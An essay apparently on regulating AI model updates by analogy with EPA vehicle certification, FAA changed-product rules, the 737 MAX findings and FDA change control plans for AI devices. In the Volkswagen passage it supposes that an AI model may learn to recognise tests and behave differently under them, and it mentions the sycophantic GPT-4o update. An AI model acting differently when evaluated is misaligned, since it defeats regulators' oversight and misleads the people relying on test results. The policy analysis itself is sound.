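The manufacturer also has to allow for ageing. If a new car emits 0.018 grams of a pollutant per mile and durability tests suggest that wear will add 0.007, the manufacturer compares the total, 0.025, with the limit. Each certificate covers at most one model year.

Under the eCFR's carryover rule, a manufacturer may submit data from a similar certified vehicle if it determines that the data represent a case equivalent to or worse than the new vehicle. OpenAI's checkpoint of o1 would fail this condition for dangerous capabilities if the released model was better, as OpenAI employee Roon said.

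### Changes on the production line

Manufacturers also alter cars during the model year. The rules call this a running change, and the eCFR's *Addition of a vehicle after certification; and changes to a vehicle* sets out the procedure:

1. The manufacturer decides, from an engineering evaluation, testing or both, that all affected vehicles will still meet the standards.
2. It notifies the EPA when it makes the change, or earlier, and may start production without waiting for approval.
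3. The EPA may ask for more tests. The manufacturer then has 30 days to supply the data, unless the agency allows longer, or it must reverse the change.
4. If the vehicles turn out not to meet the standards, the manufacturer must reverse the change. By using this procedure, it has also agreed to recall the affected vehicles and fix them at no cost to their owners.

Each notice gives the reason for the change, its effect on emissions and enough information to tell whether a particular car has the change. The manufacturer also attaches a summary of every running change to the test group since certification, so the EPA can see how small changes have added up.

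This procedure suits the pace of AI updates better than full approval of every version. A developer could release a patch on its own judgement if it told the regulator and was ready to produce evidence within a month. Reversing a change is also easier for a hosted model than for a car. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. However, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy.

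The risk is that a change does harm before the regulator reacts. If a running change makes cars slightly dirtier, a month of extra pollution does limited harm. But a month may be too long if a change makes a model much better at helping someone build a weapon, so a regulator would probably still need to require full assessment before release for changes that could affect the most severe risks.

### Testing vehicles that people have driven

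After certification, manufacturers have to test cars borrowed from ordinary owners or lessees. A large manufacturer needs the following numbers for its bigger test groups:

| Annual sales of the test group | Cars with at least 10,000 miles | Cars with at least 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 50,001 to 250,000 | 3 | 5 |
| More than 250,000 | 4 | 6 |

Smaller groups can qualify for lighter requirements. The manufacturer tests the cars as received, without repairing them first, and reports any failure within 72 hours. If at least half of the cars tested from a group emit 1.30 times the standard or more for a pollutant, the manufacturer normally has to test at least ten more. It can stop after five if their average emissions are below 75% of the standard for every pollutant and no car exceeds any limit.

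A comparable check on AI would test the service that customers use, through ordinary accounts and with the provider's normal settings. Evaluators could then find faults that tests of the stored weights would miss, such as a classifier that had stopped running. But they would need far more than six observations, because an AI model can answer one question safely and a slightly different one dangerously, while cars from one production line are nearly alike.

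Products can also behave differently when someone tests them. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emission tests and cut pollution only during those tests. The rules now require manufacturers to list each device that alters the emission controls and explain why it is not a "defeat device". An AI developer can't provide the same assurance by listing a model's components, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone designing it to.

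### Choosing a worst case among AI models

The hardest part of the emissions system to copy is choosing which vehicle to test. Engineers understand combustion well enough to predict which configuration will pollute the most, but evaluators have much weaker grounds for predicting which version of an AI model will be the most dangerous. The most dangerous version may also differ from one kind of danger to another, just as the ranking of the GPT-4o snapshots depended on the test.

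Suppose a developer has a general version, a coding version and a fast version, with these results:

| Version | Hacking tasks solved | Biology questions answered correctly | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 40% | 62% | 1% |
| Coding | 55% | 50% | 2% |
| Fast | 25% | 41% | 4% |

Each version is the worst case for one risk. Testing only the general version would understate the hacking risk by 15 percentage points and miss most of the harmful answers. The developer could choose a separate worst-case version for each risk, as car makers do for fuel vapour, but it would still need some results from every version to choose correctly.

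An AI developer could run a cheap screening test on all the versions and reserve the expensive tests for the highest scorer in each area. This would save most of the cost if the cheap test ranked the versions correctly. The approach would be unreliable for newly discovered risks, because evaluators wouldn't yet have a good screening test for them.

### When an aircraft counts as changed

A type certificate is official approval of an aircraft design. When a manufacturer changes the design, it can usually apply for an amended certificate instead of starting again. (Another company can also obtain a supplemental certificate for a modification.)

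The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its rules for certifying changed aviation products in 2000. Its final rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, cited a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones. The FAA's notice of the same title (2013) explains that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. It also states that the rule is meant to make manufacturers evaluate a proposed change and its effect on the product, not recertify the whole product.

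The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* contains the main test. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer may use earlier rules. A change is automatically significant if it meets either of two criteria:

- The aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction.
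- The assumptions used to certify the original product are no longer valid.

The FAA has to consider each change together with all earlier relevant ones, so a manufacturer can't avoid the test by splitting a large change into small ones. Even for a significant change, the manufacturer doesn't have to meet the latest rules in areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting them would be impractical or add little safety.

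Some changes are so extensive that the aircraft needs a new type certificate. The FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) gives examples that help to separate the categories:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A new material for individual parts | Not significant |
| An entire wing made of composite material instead of metal | Significant |
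| Two engines on the wings instead of four | New type certificate |

The committee, which advises the FAA, also notes that a new software version, for instance, can change an aircraft's functions without any physical change.

The idea of "assumptions used for certification" would be useful for AI. A developer could record that it had tested a model without internet access, with a certain reasoning budget and with all its classifiers running. If it later gave the model a browser, the assumption about internet access would no longer hold, even though the weights were the same. The conditions that developers must list under the EU's Code of Practice serve a similar purpose.

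In aviation, however, the committee found that manufacturers and regulators had difficulty applying the phrase's current definition consistently, and that some people saw it as a "wild card" for calling a change significant. It proposed counting the assumptions as invalid when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the original way of showing compliance no longer works. An international group of regulators had worried that fewer changes would count as significant under an earlier, related definition.

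The baseline is also disputed. Under one proposal, the FAA would compare an aircraft with a "reference type design", a configuration for which the manufacturer had documented the whole product's compliance. The regulators' group wants this reference to meet one agreed edition of the rules without exceptions. The committee generally doesn't favour the idea, partly because large changes often take longer than the time allowed for an application, and a new application date could bring in newer rules. It offered a compromise in case the FAA goes ahead.

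Anthropic's earlier policy used a similar baseline, the last comprehensively assessed model. To run new tests against such a baseline, an AI developer would have to keep that model available.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX inquiries found

The committee's work follows from a 2020 law that Congress passed after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had approved the MAX in 2017 by amending the type certificate of the 737, a design from the 1960s.

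The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents a false reading activated it repeatedly.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the horizontal tail in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An assessment of the first version was therefore a poor guide to the second.

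The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended that regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, including other systems and the crew. In 2021, the US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing models, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

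Despite these findings, many aircraft assessed by how they differ from an earlier model have been safe, and focusing on what is new can direct attention to the right place. But the method depends on someone correctly identifying everything the change affects. In the MAX, that included the pilots, who had to recognise a malfunction while several other warnings were going off.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, with less severe consequences, when it judged the parts of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o separately and missed their combined effect. Such effects are harder to trace in a language model than in an aircraft, where engineers can often follow a change from one component to the next, because fine-tuning adjusts weights that contribute to many behaviours. An AI regulator that borrowed the aircraft rule would need a broad set of regression tests (repeats of earlier tests to check that nothing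 has got worse), including tests of behaviour that the developer did not expect to change.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

Software that analyses scans or heart rhythms can count as a medical device, and a significant change to one often requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This makes it harder to update AI software as new data becomes available. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the manufacturer make specified updates without a new submission for each one.

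The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In a plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If an update falls within the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it and document the result. A change outside the plan goes through the usual process, which may require a new submission.

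A hypothetical program detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan lets the maker retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The maker must test each new version on a fixed set that includes 400 scans with a stroke, and the version's sensitivity, the share of those strokes it detects, must be at least 90%. The approved version detects 368, or 92%.

| Proposed update | Result | What the maker can do |
|---|---|---|
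| Retrained on scans from new hospitals | 372 strokes detected (93%) | Release it under the plan |
| Retrained on scans from another scanner | 356 strokes detected (89%) | Not release it under the plan |
| Extended to detect brain tumours | 372 strokes detected (93%) | Ask whether it needs a new submission, since the plan doesn't cover tumours |

A fixed limit prevents gradual decline. If the plan only required each version to score within two points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule.

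The maker and the FDA still have to settle details such as whether the limit applies to the measured score or to the bottom of its confidence interval. With 400 scans, a measured sensitivity of 92% has a 95% interval of roughly 89% to 94%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 90% limit. A version would need to detect about 372 strokes to keep the whole interval above 90%.

An overall score can also hide a problem in one group. Suppose 40 of the 400 scans come from an older type of scanner, and an update reduces the number of strokes detected in them from 36 to 28. Sensitivity for those patients falls from 90% to 70%. If nothing else changes, total detections fall from 368 to 360, exactly 90%, and the update passes. A good plan would therefore also set limits for important groups.

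Reusing the same test set creates another difficulty. A version with a true sensitivity of 89% has about a 29% chance of detecting at least 360 strokes in a random set of 400. A maker that tried several such versions and released the first to pass would be much more likely to release an inadequate one. It could reduce this risk by limiting attempts or by saving some scans for the final check.

### Change plans for general-purpose AI

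Developers of general-purpose AI could use change plans for routine updates. A plan for safeguard patches might let a developer adjust a classifier immediately if the new version still blocked at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests and no more than 2% of harmless ones. This would remove the uncertainty under the EU's Code about whether an urgent repair has to wait for paperwork. Similar plans could cover compressing a model's weights or moving it to new hardware, because the developer intends the model's behaviour to stay the same.

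Plans would work much less well for new post-training. A stroke detector has a defined medical purpose, so its maker can list the errors that matter, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know which abilities further training will produce. A developer can set acceptance limits only for behaviours it has thought to measure. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan based on its existing tests would probably have allowed the update.

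In *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Stein and Dunlop drew on the FDA's oversight of medical products to propose stricter checks on foundation models, including before release. Developers would have to show that their models are safe.

Carpenter and Ezell examined the case for approval regulation for AI in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* and found that it fits poorly in several ways. They argued that the product being regulated is hard to define, that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms, and that many parties develop and deploy a model. They did not reject approval regulation altogether, and they thought better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could help overcome some of these problems.

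The vehicle and aircraft rules partly answer the first objection, since regulators in both sectors have found workable ways to define a product that comes in many versions. These precedents are less helpful when the harms are uncertain. The EPA can compare a car's emissions with a limit in grams per mile, and the FDA can ask how many strokes a program misses, but developers have not agreed on a comparable measurement for the most severe AI risks.
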